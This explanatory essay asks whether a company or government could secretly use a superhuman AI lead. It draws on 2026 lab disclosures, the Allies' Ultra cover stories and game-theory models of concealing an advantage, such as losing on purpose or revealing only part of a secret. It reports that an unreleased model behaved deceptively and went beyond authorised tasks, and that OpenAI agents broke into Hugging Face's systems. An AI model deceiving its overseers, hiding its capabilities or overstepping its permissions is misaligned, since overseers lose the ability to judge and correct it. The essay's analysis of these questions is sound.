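# Which uses of a secret superhuman AI lead could go undetected

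## What does it mean to use an AI lead in secret?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they run each new model on their own computers before anyone outside can try it. Governments can train models too. A company or government could in principle end up with a system far better than any rival's and keep it secret. To gain much from the system, its owner would have to use it for research, intelligence, trading, product design or war, and these uses change things that other people can see.

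A hidden lead is an advantage in AI capability that the holder's rivals don't know about or badly underestimate. If everyone believes a laboratory is two months ahead when it is three years ahead, most of its lead is hidden, even if the laboratory is well known. The signature of a use is the set of observable traces it leaves, such as events, money flows, power use, products or wreckage. An observer is anyone placed to notice a signature, such as a rival state, competitor, regulator, customer or journalist. A cover story is a false but believable explanation of how the holder got a result, meant to hide the true source. The holder might need one only when someone asks questions, because silence can be enough until then.

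Most of what follows concerns internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, they expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them, for commercial reasons. A model that can do the work of AI researchers replaces the scarcest labour a laboratory has, and selling access to it gives competitors the same labour. Delaney and Acharya (2025) make the same argument in *The Hidden AI Frontier* and add that models already spend months inside a company before release. Companies also have a security motive, since thieves are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concedes this in a footnote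 to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay that otherwise presses laboratories to disclose more.

### Three secrets, and the case of Ultra

Keeping a lead hidden means keeping three things secret: that the capability exists, that its holder has used it, and how large it is. Any one of these can become known while the others stay secret. A rival may learn that a laboratory has trained a remarkable model without being able to tell which events resulted from its use. A use can also become public before its source is known. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. The size of a lead is the hardest for outsiders to determine, because a few impressive results show only the minimum a system can do.

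The standard historical comparison is Ultra, the Allied intelligence that came from reading high-grade Axis ciphers in the Second World War, above all German traffic enciphered on the Enigma machine. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England did much of the work. The Allies kept their success secret even though its effects were visible for years to an enemy with strong reason to look for the cause. The German command knew that Britain employed codebreakers and could count its own lost ships and submarines, but it did not know that the codebreakers were succeeding. It relied on Enigma until the end of the war, in part because the Allies were careful about how they acted on what they read. The wider public learned of Ultra only in the 1970s.

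### The gaps already on record

No laboratory is known to have anything like Ultra in AI. But laboratories now commonly run models that are ahead of the ones they sell, and events in 2026 show when some of them did so. Most of the dated cases come from mathematics, where results are easy to publicize and fairly easy to check.

In February OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians, and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In May it shared a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. OpenAI published the ten advances on 1 August. Willison (2026), an AI blogger, noted that OpenAI credited them to an internal version of Astra, its next major model, and claimed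 to have spent less than $2,000 on each. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers about a month later.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had settled a roughly 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid motion. The company called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and said the effort began on 1 September, one week before the announcement.

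In the largest case, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same model on 6 October. That number slightly overstates the achievement. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results, and a family can hold several versions of one argument. The model had worked through roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These corrections affected only a small share of the collection, but independent mathematicians have yet to check most of it.

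OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours' worth of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium subscription. That little computing would hardly show in a data centre's electricity use. If OpenAI had kept the manuscripts private, probably only the people who knew about them could have revealed them.

GPT-6.1 Astra created a different kind of gap, because OpenAI finished the model and planned to sell it, then held it back. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company announced the decision on 28 September, ahead of a planned October launch. In internal tests, the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and had gone beyond the tasks its users authorised. It was also more capable at complex work, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the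 plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and OpenAI kept refining the underlying model. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed these gaps itself, often within weeks, so they were hardly hidden leads. They are also small compared with the lead for which secrecy would matter most, a system far better than people at nearly everything, though how small is debatable. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew in late November on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the released ones. According to the same account, no internal model has yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. The sources are anonymous and put no figure on "far more powerful", so their accounts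 are evidence of a sizeable gap but not of its exact size.

Mills also reports a debate inside the laboratories over whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Neither company has announced such a policy. If one stopped releasing its models, outsiders could no longer test them, which is their best regular check on how capable the company's AI is.

A company's internal models seem to be ahead of its public ones by anywhere from about a month, as with the August version of Astra, to several months. In 2025 Willison reproduced a statement from OpenAI's side that people at a frontier laboratory usually know where capabilities stand "months before anyone else". One company's lead over the next is harder to establish, but it does not look long. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. By 24 November a mathematician at Anthropic had used a research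 version of its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. According to Exame, the communities that maintain Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and its mathematical library say they have verified that proof. The two companies' announcements were therefore roughly eleven weeks apart, though this does not show when either could first have done such work. A lead of months is of little use for anything that takes years to produce results, whether or not the lead stays secret.

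Laboratories guard the size of their lead as a separate secret, but OpenAI recently disclosed some of this information. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's internal scores for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of unseen text (lower is better). On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and at around 0.76 the models began to consistently resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but justified publishing them by the need for shared safety limits.

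Other laboratories' figures are not available. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the measure covers only the first phase of training. He adds that the score depends on how a model divides text into units, which makes comparison between companies awkward. He also reads OpenAI's graph as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. So rivals now know that OpenAI has a better model than the ones it sells, and roughly how much better on one scale, but they cannot use this to rank the companies.

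Sometimes a laboratory announces a use of its AI, but outsiders still can't tell how large its lead is. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the framework beneath much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the proof is the model's strongest result or a mistake.

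### Four measures, at a card table

Whether a use can stay hidden depends on what trace it leaves, who can see that trace, what innocent explanation could account for it instead of AI, and how much of the gain the holder must give up to stay hidden. All four factors apply to a poker player who can secretly see the opponent's hand, and that case is simple enough to calculate in full.

Suppose that on the last round of betting the pot holds $100 and the opponent bets another $100. The player has a middling hand, which beats a bluff and loses to anything the opponent would bet in earnest. Calling costs $100 and wins $200 if the opponent is bluffing. If the opponent bluffs one time in three, an honest player who calls breaks even:

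$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 200-\tfrac{2}{3}\times 100=0$$

A player who sees the opponent's cards calls every bluff, folds to every real hand, and makes an average of $200/3, or about $67, each time the situation comes up.

In poker, secret use of the lead shows up as a run of calls that are always right. An honest player's calls would be right a third of the time, so five correct calls in a row would happen by luck once in 243 tries. Good folds are harder to detect, because the opponent's cards usually stay face down and nobody learns that the fold was right. But the record will still lack the losing calls that every honest player makes.

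How much people can see of a poker game depends on their role in it. An opponent sees only the hands that reach a showdown, and may remember mainly the painful ones. A spectator who takes notes all evening has better statistics. A website that hosts the game stores every card, so its operator can check the folds directly. A player could therefore fool everyone at the table and still be exposed by the website's records.

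A run of correct calls could innocently be explained by luck or skill, but luck becomes implausible sooner. Suppose an observer thinks that one player in a thousand cheats. If the only alternative is an ordinary honest player, each correct call triples the odds of cheating, and after seven in a row cheating is more likely than not. If the player might instead be an expert who reads faces well enough to get half of such calls right, each correct call only doubles the odds, and it takes ten calls, just three more.

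To last longer, the player has to lose on purpose. Suppose the player still calls every bluff but also calls a fraction *f* of the real hands, knowing those calls will lose. The average gain falls to (200/3)(1 − *f*) dollars, and the share of calls that are right falls to 1/(1 + 2*f*).

| Share of real hands called on purpose | Calls that turn out right | Average gain per bet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $67 |
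| A quarter | 67% | $50 |
| Half | 50% | $33 |
| All | 33% | $0 |

To pass for an expert, a cheat has to give up half the gain, and to pass for an ordinary player, all of it. How much the cheat can keep depends on how good the other players believe an honest player could be. Anyone secretly using an AI much better than every human expert has a similar problem, because human skill can't explain the part of the AI's advantage that no human could match.

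Hiding an advantage is especially hard in poker because the cards get turned over, the same situations recur, and everyone knows roughly how often an honest player should be right. A government that makes one good decision in a crisis gives its rivals no series of decisions to check, so it may not have to lose anything on purpose to hide its lead.

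## How did the Allies act on Ultra without revealing it?

Like the poker player, and unlike a government with one crisis to settle, the Allies used their advantage repeatedly, acting on decrypts almost daily for years. They sometimes gave up a gain on purpose to protect the secret, but their main method was to give each action a second plausible cause. A German officer who wondered how the British had found a convoy could then explain it without suspecting that his ciphers were broken.

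### From decrypt to order

Ultra was at first only a security classification that the British Admiralty put on outgoing signals, whose contents it called "Special Intelligence", according to Beesly in *The British View*. Signals marked Ultra travelled separately from all other intelligence.

Britain and the United States set out how to handle decoded enemy messages in an agreement of 17 May 1943, which the American War Department (1943) approved a month later. The British took main responsibility for German and Italian military and air force ciphers, and the Americans for Japanese ones. American officers also accepted the security regulations that British forces already followed. These made a commander-in-chief personally responsible for the secret, because a leak on one front would cut off the source on every front.

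A decrypt reached a commander in the field through a Special Liaison Unit, a small group attached to his headquarters but controlled by the codebreaking organisation in Britain. The unit's officers deciphered the message with their own ciphers and handed it to the few people entitled to see it, normally the general in command of an army or air force, his personal representative, and his senior intelligence and operations officers. The unit's commander could advise the commander-in-chief directly on whether a proposed use of the intelligence was safe.

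*US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (communications intelligence), a postwar review by the United States Communications Intelligence Board, reprints the 1944 rules. Every recipient signed a form confirming that he had read the regulations and understood the penalties. He lost access when he left his post, and his superiors were to avoid sending him anywhere the enemy might capture him. He could not carry a message outside his headquarters. The liaison unit logged every copy, then collected and destroyed those it had delivered to headquarters below army group level.

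To have his subordinates act on a decrypt, a general had to turn it into an ordinary order, worded so that an enemy who captured it could not trace it to its source. The order could never contain the exact time, date or place of a German operation, or the name of a ship that only Ultra had revealed. Officers who briefed pilots told them only what air reconnaissance might have found. The British regulations favoured secrecy in doubtful cases: "A momentary tactical advantage is not sufficient ground for taking any risk".

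### Supplying another source

Early in the war the British passed decrypts off as reports from spies. They credited the material to an imaginary agent called Boniface, and even people who knew the truth kept using the name. In November 1942 Churchill telegraphed General Harold Alexander, "Presume you have read all the Boniface" (Gilbert, 2011, *Churchill and Intelligence*). Other messages carried the prefix OL, for "Orange Leonard", in the style of signals from an individual spy.

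Brigadier John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, told the Americans that officials who knew the secret used these invented reports properly. Some who hadn't been told guessed it, handled the reports carelessly, and were outside the codebreakers' control. The rest threw the reports away as "the worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels". The disguise protected the source well, but only by attributing the best intelligence of the war to the kind of person sensible officers ignored. The British gave it up by the end of 1943, for what USCIB calls political reasons.

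Other disguises relied on real sources that could have produced the same fact. USCIB sorted the methods into five types. The Allies sent reconnaissance before an attack. They put Ultra intelligence into other reports, such as prisoner interrogations or aircrew sightings, and occasionally into reports they had made up. They credited it to easier German codes, which the enemy might expect them to read. They included its conclusions in general intelligence summaries, and they issued the carefully worded orders described above.

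American radio analysts used the easier codes in this way soon after German jets appeared on the Western Front. They had noticed that ordinary fighters took off whenever the jets did, but could not tell why. Ultra showed that the fighters were guarding the jets' airfields. The analysts then published this as a guess based on radio traffic alone, and anyone who checked the traffic would have found the guess reasonable.

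Allied staff officers in Italy disguised what they learned from Ultra. When a decrypt showed that a particular German division was about to enter the line, they could say that prisoners or aerial photographs suggested the move, but only if such prisoners or photographs existed. Otherwise, they wrote that the Germans probably needed reinforcements and named five divisions that might come, including the right one. They shortened the list as ordinary evidence arrived.

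### Convoys and supply ships

The most important rule at sea was that no one could attack a specific target known from Ultra unless air or land reconnaissance had also taken place. The British would send an aircraft over a convoy whose position they already knew. Its crew reported a sighting, and lookouts on the ships could see the aircraft and conclude that it had found them. American regulations of August 1945, which covered decrypts of a lower grade than Ultra, stated that the flight should come early enough for the enemy to believe it had prompted the attack.

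In November 1941 decrypts gave the British the routes and timings of two Axis convoys bound for Benghazi with fuel and supplies for Erwin Rommel, the German commander in North Africa. British forces sank them. Churchill then worried that a naval signal from Malta giving details of a convoy had put Ultra at risk, and he asked Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, whether it had. Menzies replied that an aircraft had sighted the ships and that the signal was based on this sighting. Later that month the British sank the *Maritza* and the *Procida*, which were carrying fuel for Rommel's aircraft, within a day of Churchill's telegram urging an attack on ships bound for Benghazi. In September 1942 they sank three of the four merchant ships in another convoy.

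The cover worked in the Mediterranean because British aircraft patrolled there anyway. In the open Atlantic, where a ship could go for weeks without seeing an aircraft, an interception was harder to explain.

In May 1941 the British captured the German navy's schedules of Enigma settings from the weather ship *München* and the submarine *U-110*. The schedules let Bletchley Park read all the wireless traffic between the German navy and its ships at sea for two months, according to Deutsch in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*. The Royal Navy used the decrypted messages to hunt the vessels that refuelled and resupplied German warships. On 4 June alone it caught the *Esso Hamburg*, the *Gonzenheim* and the *Gedania*, according to the chronology at Back to Normandy. A British interrogation report at the U-boat Archive names seven supply ships lost within a short period whose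 survivors were taken prisoner.

In the usual account, the Admiralty had decided to spare the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim* so that the Germans would not lose every ship at once, but British warships came across both by chance, and their captains did not know to leave them alone. Back to Normandy credits the interception of the *Gonzenheim* to Ultra, which would mean that the Admiralty had not decided to spare it. Either way, the Germans lost three supply ships in one day at widely separated places. A few weeks of losses like these gave them better evidence that Enigma was insecure than any single sinking could.

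### The killing of Yamamoto

The Americans took a greater risk with one attack in the Pacific, though it relied on decrypts of Japanese naval traffic and so falls outside Ultra proper. In mid-April 1943 US Navy codebreakers read the timetable for an inspection tour by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet. On 18 April American fighters flew more than 400 miles from Guadalcanal, met his aircraft over Bougainville almost exactly on schedule, and shot it down.

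The Americans spread a story that Australian coastwatchers had seen an important officer board a plane at Rabaul. The story was believable because coastwatchers did report Japanese movements from hiding places in the islands. The Americans also sent fighters back to the area on later days so that the first flight would look like one of several patrols. They did not announce Yamamoto's death before Japan did in May.

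American flight records would have disproved the story, since the fighters took off before Yamamoto did, but the Japanese could not see those records. They kept using the same basic naval code, with periodic changes, and the Americans went on reading much of it. The secret was less safe than this outcome suggests, because talk of the codebreaking spread among American airmen who were not supposed to know about it.

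### Why the Germans kept trusting Enigma

The German navy investigated its losses several times. *Search for Security*, a study of the surviving investigations, concludes that the investigators used flawed methods and refused to take seriously rather obvious signs that the Allies were reading Enigma. They blamed the losses on Allied agents and, above all, on Allied superiority in radar and other means of locating ships.

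The German investigators had reasons to trust Enigma. It could be set up in an enormous number of ways, and the Germans changed the settings regularly. German experts accepted that the enemy would capture machines and lists of settings, but thought this would expose traffic only until the next change. According to Deutsch, they also assumed that an enemy would need years to work out a single setting. By the summer of 1941, Bletchley Park could do it in days using bombes, electromechanical machines that tested possible settings at high speed. The investigators were right that Enigma was hard to break, but they had not imagined how much machinery their enemy would build to break it.

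They also had warnings from outside the navy. After the fall of Poland the Germans captured some Polish cryptanalysts, who claimed past success against German ciphers. *Der Fall Wicher* reports that the German high command sent two cryptanalysts to question them. Evidence of past success did not prove that anyone could read the current traffic, and the Germans had since changed their procedures.

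The Allies reinforced the Germans' mistaken explanation. The US Navy gave its Atlantic commanders U-boat positions as estimates, supposedly from direction finding, which locates a radio transmitter by taking bearings on its signals. German officers concluded that the Allies had invented a new long-range detector. Most of the US Navy credited its success to direction finding. USCIB claims that the enemy never suspected the truth about these operations.

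The Germans did suspect something, though, at least on other fronts. At the end of February 1943 a decrypt revealed that Rommel would attack at Medenine in Tunisia, and Montgomery rushed 400 tanks and more than 800 guns there. Rommel attacked on 6 March and lost 52 of his 140 tanks, while the British lost none. Three days later new decrypts showed that the Germans had become suspicious of how much British intelligence knew. According to Gilbert, it became clear only later that they still did not imagine their machine ciphers were vulnerable.

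On 1 February 1942 the German navy introduced a fourth rotor, an extra wheel in the enciphering mechanism, for U-boats in the Atlantic. It did so as a precaution and had not concluded that anyone was reading its messages. Bletchley Park could not read that traffic again until December, which did great damage to the Allies. Deutsch, writing in 1977, before most of the records were open, dates the fourth rotor to March 1943, when the codebreakers faced a second, much shorter gap, and attributes the 1942 blackout to a new code book and cipher. Later accounts favour February 1942.

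In the two months of 1941 when the British read everything, U-boats attacked only one of some fifty North Atlantic convoys. In May and June 1942, during the blackout, one group of six U-boats intercepted five of six westbound convoys. A German analyst comparing the two periods might have noticed that convoys became easier to find soon after the cipher changed. The comparison would not have been decisive, though, because the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, and the U-boats had many poorly protected new targets off its coast.

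British officers could be just as complacent. German codebreakers read British naval ciphers for years while the Royal Navy ignored growing signs of it. The Royal Navy finally replaced the ciphers after the British decrypted a signal in which the German submarine command told U-boats that its information came from British dispatches. The Allied rules on rewording orders existed to prevent exactly this kind of disclosure.

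### What the secrecy cost

The Americans learned how much harm excessive secrecy could do before they joined the British system. In 1941 they were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, under the name Magic. The congressional committee that investigated Pearl Harbor found that those with access to Magic had treated the secret that the codes were broken as more important than the information in the messages. Many Washington officials who made policy on Japan knew nothing of the most relevant evidence. The committee thought that a careful paraphrase could have informed those officials while protecting the source, which is roughly what the later rules allowed.

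Even under those rules, some people went without information they could have used. The chief operations officer at US Fifth Army headquarters in Italy did not receive Ultra. During the fighting on Okinawa, an American corps commander's staff complained that vague operational messages were a poor substitute for the raw decrypts, which they wanted to judge for themselves.

French units fighting under American command in 1944 and 1945 received Ultra intelligence only in disguised form. For about six months the French First Army protested that American estimates of the German forces opposite it were far too low. The Americans estimated German strength at about a quarter of the French army's, while the French estimated it at four times their own. The liaison officer who reported this knew why the American figure was good but could not tell the French, who came to trust the American estimates only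 gradually.

The best-known story of the Allies sacrificing lives to protect Ultra is false. In *The Ultra Secret* (1974), which made the story famous, the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham claimed that a decrypt had named Coventry as a target hours before the German air raid of 14 November 1940, and that Churchill chose not to warn the city rather than risk revealing that Britain could read Enigma. The raid killed more than 500 people.

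Historians who studied the records as they opened, including F. H. Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, found no such decrypt. Enigma decrypts had revealed that the Germans planned a very large moonlit raid, code-named Moonlight Sonata, but not where. British air intelligence thought London or the south of England was the likeliest target. Churchill set off for the country that afternoon but turned back to London because he expected the bombers there. The RAF had prepared countermeasures against the raid wherever it fell, and it sent up more than a hundred fighters that night, with almost no success. Accounts differ on whether the German navigation beams, which British listeners picked up that afternoon, pointed to Coventry in time to help. But the beams were a separate source from Enigma, so nobody had to ignore them to protect it.

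Winterbotham, who wrote largely from memory, also claimed that Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding lost his post as head of Fighter Command after the Battle of Britain because he could not cite Ultra to defend his decisions. Deutsch takes this seriously, but Winterbotham's error over Coventry is a reason for caution. The well-documented harms of the secrecy are less dramatic, and most came from keeping competent people ignorant. The number of targets the Allies left alone to protect Ultra is harder to establish, because there is rarely a record of why an attack was not launched.

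### Why the secret lasted

The cover stories were believable because the methods they credited were real. Allied radar and direction finding were improving quickly, long-range aircraft were closing the gaps in Atlantic air cover, and the Allies did have coastwatchers and spies. In the spring of 1943 these methods helped sink U-boats alongside Ultra, so a German investigator who blamed them was partly right. To detect the codebreaking, he would have had to work out that they could not account for all the losses, which was hard because the Germans did not know how good Allied equipment was.

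Allied strength also reduced the need for disguise. American air commands in Europe attacked villages behind the German front every day. When staff officers learned from Ultra that a division was gathering in one of them, they added that village to the next target list. The Germans could not tell that bombers had struck the village for a special reason.

The Allies could also check whether the deception was working, because the Germans discussed their suspicions and plans over Enigma. In May 1943, two weeks after the British floated a body with forged letters ashore in Spain, a decrypt showed the German high command preparing to defend Greece instead of Sicily. Decrypts would probably also have warned the Allies of a general move away from Enigma. Deutsch argues that the Germans could hardly have abandoned the machine, or fixed its weaknesses, without soon revealing it. Replacing Enigma would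 also have been slow and expensive because the Germans had issued it throughout their armed forces, so an officer who doubted the machine needed strong evidence to justify the change.

The Allies kept Ultra secret well, but not perfectly. Recipients knew the penalties for disclosing it, and wartime censors could stop newspapers from printing leaks. Even so, John Cairncross passed decrypts from Bletchley Park to Moscow. His leak did not ruin the source, because the Soviet Union was also fighting Germany and had good reason to keep it quiet.

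After 1945, battles could no longer expose Ultra. Only people and documents could reveal it, and the British and American governments kept the people silent and the documents secret. The cover stories also continued to mislead, and Deutsch admits that historians of the war had often repeated them as fact.

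## Why does using a secret advantage tend to give it away?

The British had a rule against risking Ultra for a momentary advantage. Every use of the intelligence carried some risk, so a commander who took the rule literally could hardly have used Ultra at all. In practice the Allies weighed each case separately, comparing the value of a convoy with the chance of losing the source. Political scientists and game theorists have since modelled parts of that judgement mathematically.

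### Waiting for the right moment

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) groups cracked codes with double agents, spies and new weapons. A government can use any of these to surprise an enemy, but doing so usually risks losing the resource. It has to choose between using the resource now and saving it for a more important event.

He illustrated the choice with a dice game in which waiting costs money. A player who accepts the first roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises the average to $8.25, but holding out for a six loses $3. (The figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can cash in one roll at $3 a point.)

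Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the idea to methods of breaking into computer systems, though their formula would suit any secret resource. It uses these quantities:

- *s* is what is at stake this year. The holder knows this year's stakes but only the probabilities of later ones.
- *T* is the threshold. The holder uses the resource only in years when *s* is at least *T*, and Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) is the chance that a given year qualifies.
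- *G*(*T*) is the average gain from using the resource in a qualifying year.
- *S*, or stealth, is the probability that the resource is still usable next year if the holder uses it now.
- *P*, or persistence, is the probability that it is still usable next year if the holder leaves it alone.
- *w* is the discount factor. A gain next year is worth *w* times the same gain today.
- *V* is the expected value of having the resource, counting all future uses.

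In a qualifying year, the holder gains *G*(*T*) on average and still has the resource next year with probability *S*. In any other year the holder gains nothing and still has the resource with probability *P*. The value of the resource is therefore

$$V=\Pr(s\ge T)\,[G(T)+wSV]+[1-\Pr(s\ge T)]\,wPV$$

Collecting the terms in *V* gives

$$V=\frac{\Pr(s\ge T)\,G(T)}{(1-wP)+\Pr(s\ge T)\,w(P-S)}$$

The holder chooses the *T* that makes *V* largest. Using the resource cuts its chance of surviving the year from *P* to *S*, which lowers expected future gains by *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. The holder should use it when today's stakes are higher than that loss.

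Axelrod and Iliev work through a case with *w* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.8, where the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. If *S* is also 0.8, using the resource adds no risk, so the holder should use it every year. The average gain is 3.5, and *V* is 3.5/0.28, or 12.5. If *S* is only 0.1, the holder does best to wait for stakes of 3 or more:

$$V=\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 4.5}{0.28+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.63}=\frac{3}{0.70}\approx 4.29$$

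Each use then reduces future value by 0.63 × 4.29, or about 2.7, so the holder should act on an opportunity worth 3 but not on one worth 2.

In international affairs a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev suggest representing this with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The last column of the table applies their formula to those stakes.

| Lowest of the six stakes acted on | Value at *S* = 0.8, stakes 1 to 6 | Value at *S* = 0.1, stakes 1 to 6 | Value at *S* = 0.1, stakes 1 to 32 |
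|---|---|---|---|
| First (1) | 12.50 | 3.85 | 11.5 |
| Second (2) | 11.90 | 4.14 | 12.8 |
| Third (3 or 4) | 10.71 | 4.29 | 14.3 |
| Fourth (4 or 8) | 8.93 | 4.20 | 15.7 |
| Fifth (5 or 16) | 6.55 | 3.74 | 16.3 |
| Sixth (6 or 32) | 3.57 | 2.60 | 13.9 |

When the stakes are uneven, the holder should wait until they reach 16, which leaves the resource unused in two years out of three. Axelrod and Iliev warn governments against judging their vulnerability by what they see in quiet times, because an attacker may be saving its best methods for a crisis. A thief who lives off stolen card numbers faces much the same stakes every day and has no reason to wait.

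The Allies' cover stories worked by raising *S*, the chance that Enigma would stay readable after an attack. When *S* is high, the best policy is to use the secret often, even when the stakes are ordinary, which is roughly what the Allies did with Ultra.

### When a rival learns from every move

In Axelrod's model the holder either still has the resource or has lost it, but a real rival often grows suspicious gradually and adjusts as it does. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied this kind of learning between 1965 and 1968, in research for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on arms control negotiations. In their basic model, two players repeat the same game many times, but only one of them knows which game it is, and the other has to work it out from the first player's moves.

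Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018) introduces the theory with three small examples. In each, a coin toss selects table A or table B, and only the holder of the secret sees the result. In every round the holder picks a row while the rival picks a column, and the rival pays the holder the number in that cell of the selected table. Both then see the row and column, but the rival does not see the payment.

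In one example the holder should use the secret freely:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The holder plays the top row if the table is A and the bottom row if it is B. Each of these rows contains only zeros, so the holder never loses anything, even after the rival has worked out which table is in use. Without knowing the table, the holder would lose 1/4 a round on average.

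Small changes to the numbers make the same behaviour ruinous:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the holder again plays top in A and bottom in B, it wins 1/2 on average in the first round, while the rival is still guessing. But its choice of row reveals the table, so from then on the rival picks the column that contains only zeros and the holder wins nothing. A holder who ignores the secret and tosses a coin to choose each row wins 1/4 on average in every round. The two approaches have the same average total after two rounds, and ignoring the secret gives the higher total from the third round on. In the long run the holder can't average more than 1/4 a round, the same as a player who never knew the secret.

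The secret can still add something in a game of limited length. In this example, a result in an earlier version of the survey (Renault, 2008) limits the gain to 1/√*n* a round over *n* rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the holder makes 2,500 without using the secret and could make at most 100 more by using it.

The remaining example rewards a mixture of candour and concealment:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

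If the holder reveals which table is in play, the rival plays the middle column in A or the left column in B, and the holder gets nothing. If the holder ignores the secret, the rival plays the right column, where the gains and losses of the two tables cancel out, so the holder again gets nothing on average.

The best strategy reveals part of the secret. If the table is A, the holder picks the top row with probability 3/4 and the bottom row with probability 1/4. If the table is B, the holder reverses these probabilities. The holder then plays the chosen row in every round.

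A rival who sees the top row will believe that A is three times as likely as B. It then loses 3 on average if it picks the left column (3/4 of 4) and 1 if it picks the middle column (1/4 of 4). It also loses 1 on average with the right column, where it loses 2 three times in four and gains 2 otherwise. So the rival loses an average of at least 1 a round whatever it does, and the same is true if it sees the bottom row. To achieve this, the holder has to play the worse row a quarter of the time.

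Aumann and Maschler worked out the most that a holder can earn in any such game. Let *u*(*p*) be what the holder earns by ignoring the secret when the rival thinks table A has probability *p*. In the last example *u*(1/2) is 0, but *u*(1/4) and *u*(3/4) are both 1. By revealing a little, the holder moves the rival's belief from 1/2 to one of those two values and earns the average:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u\!\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,u\!\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)=1$$

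The holder can lead the rival to any set of beliefs whose average, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the rival's starting belief. The long-run value of the secret is the best result the holder can get from any such set. Game theorists write this value as cav *u*, short for the concavification of *u*.

The rival in these games knows that the holder has a secret, whereas the rivals of a laboratory with a hidden lead may not. The theory can still apply. Renault mentions a conflict in which one side may be able to understand the other's communications, so table A could stand for a safe cipher and table B for a broken one. The rival will learn from the holder's moves as long as it thinks its cipher might be broken. German investigators thought this very unlikely, and years of suspicious losses hardly changed their minds.

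A holder may also face several rivals who watch one another. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) studies a holder playing a separate game against each of two rivals. If the rivals can't see each other's games, the holder's total is the sum of the two games' values. If they can, a move against one also informs the other, and it is no longer obvious that the holder can earn that sum. Financial markets are an extreme case because every trader can see the price. Economists usually study that case with Kyle's model of informed trading.

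### A rival who eventually walks away

In *Strategically Acting on Information*, Wang (2024) studies a rival who tolerates some suspicion but breaks off contact for good once that suspicion passes a limit. The paper starts from a scene in the film *The Imitation Game* in which Alan Turing promises to calculate which attacks the Allies should stop and which they should let through.

In each round of Wang's game the rival makes a choice, and the holder, who secretly knows it, pretends to guess. A correct guess, or hit, earns 1 and a miss earns 0. The rival thinks that the holder is a guesser with some unknown rate of success. Its initial opinion is a Beta(*α*, *β*) distribution, which amounts to having already seen *α* hits and *β* misses. After *x* more hits and *y* more misses, the rival's estimate of the success rate is

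$$\frac{\alpha+x}{\alpha+\beta+x+y}$$

It quits as soon as this estimate exceeds a threshold *c*.

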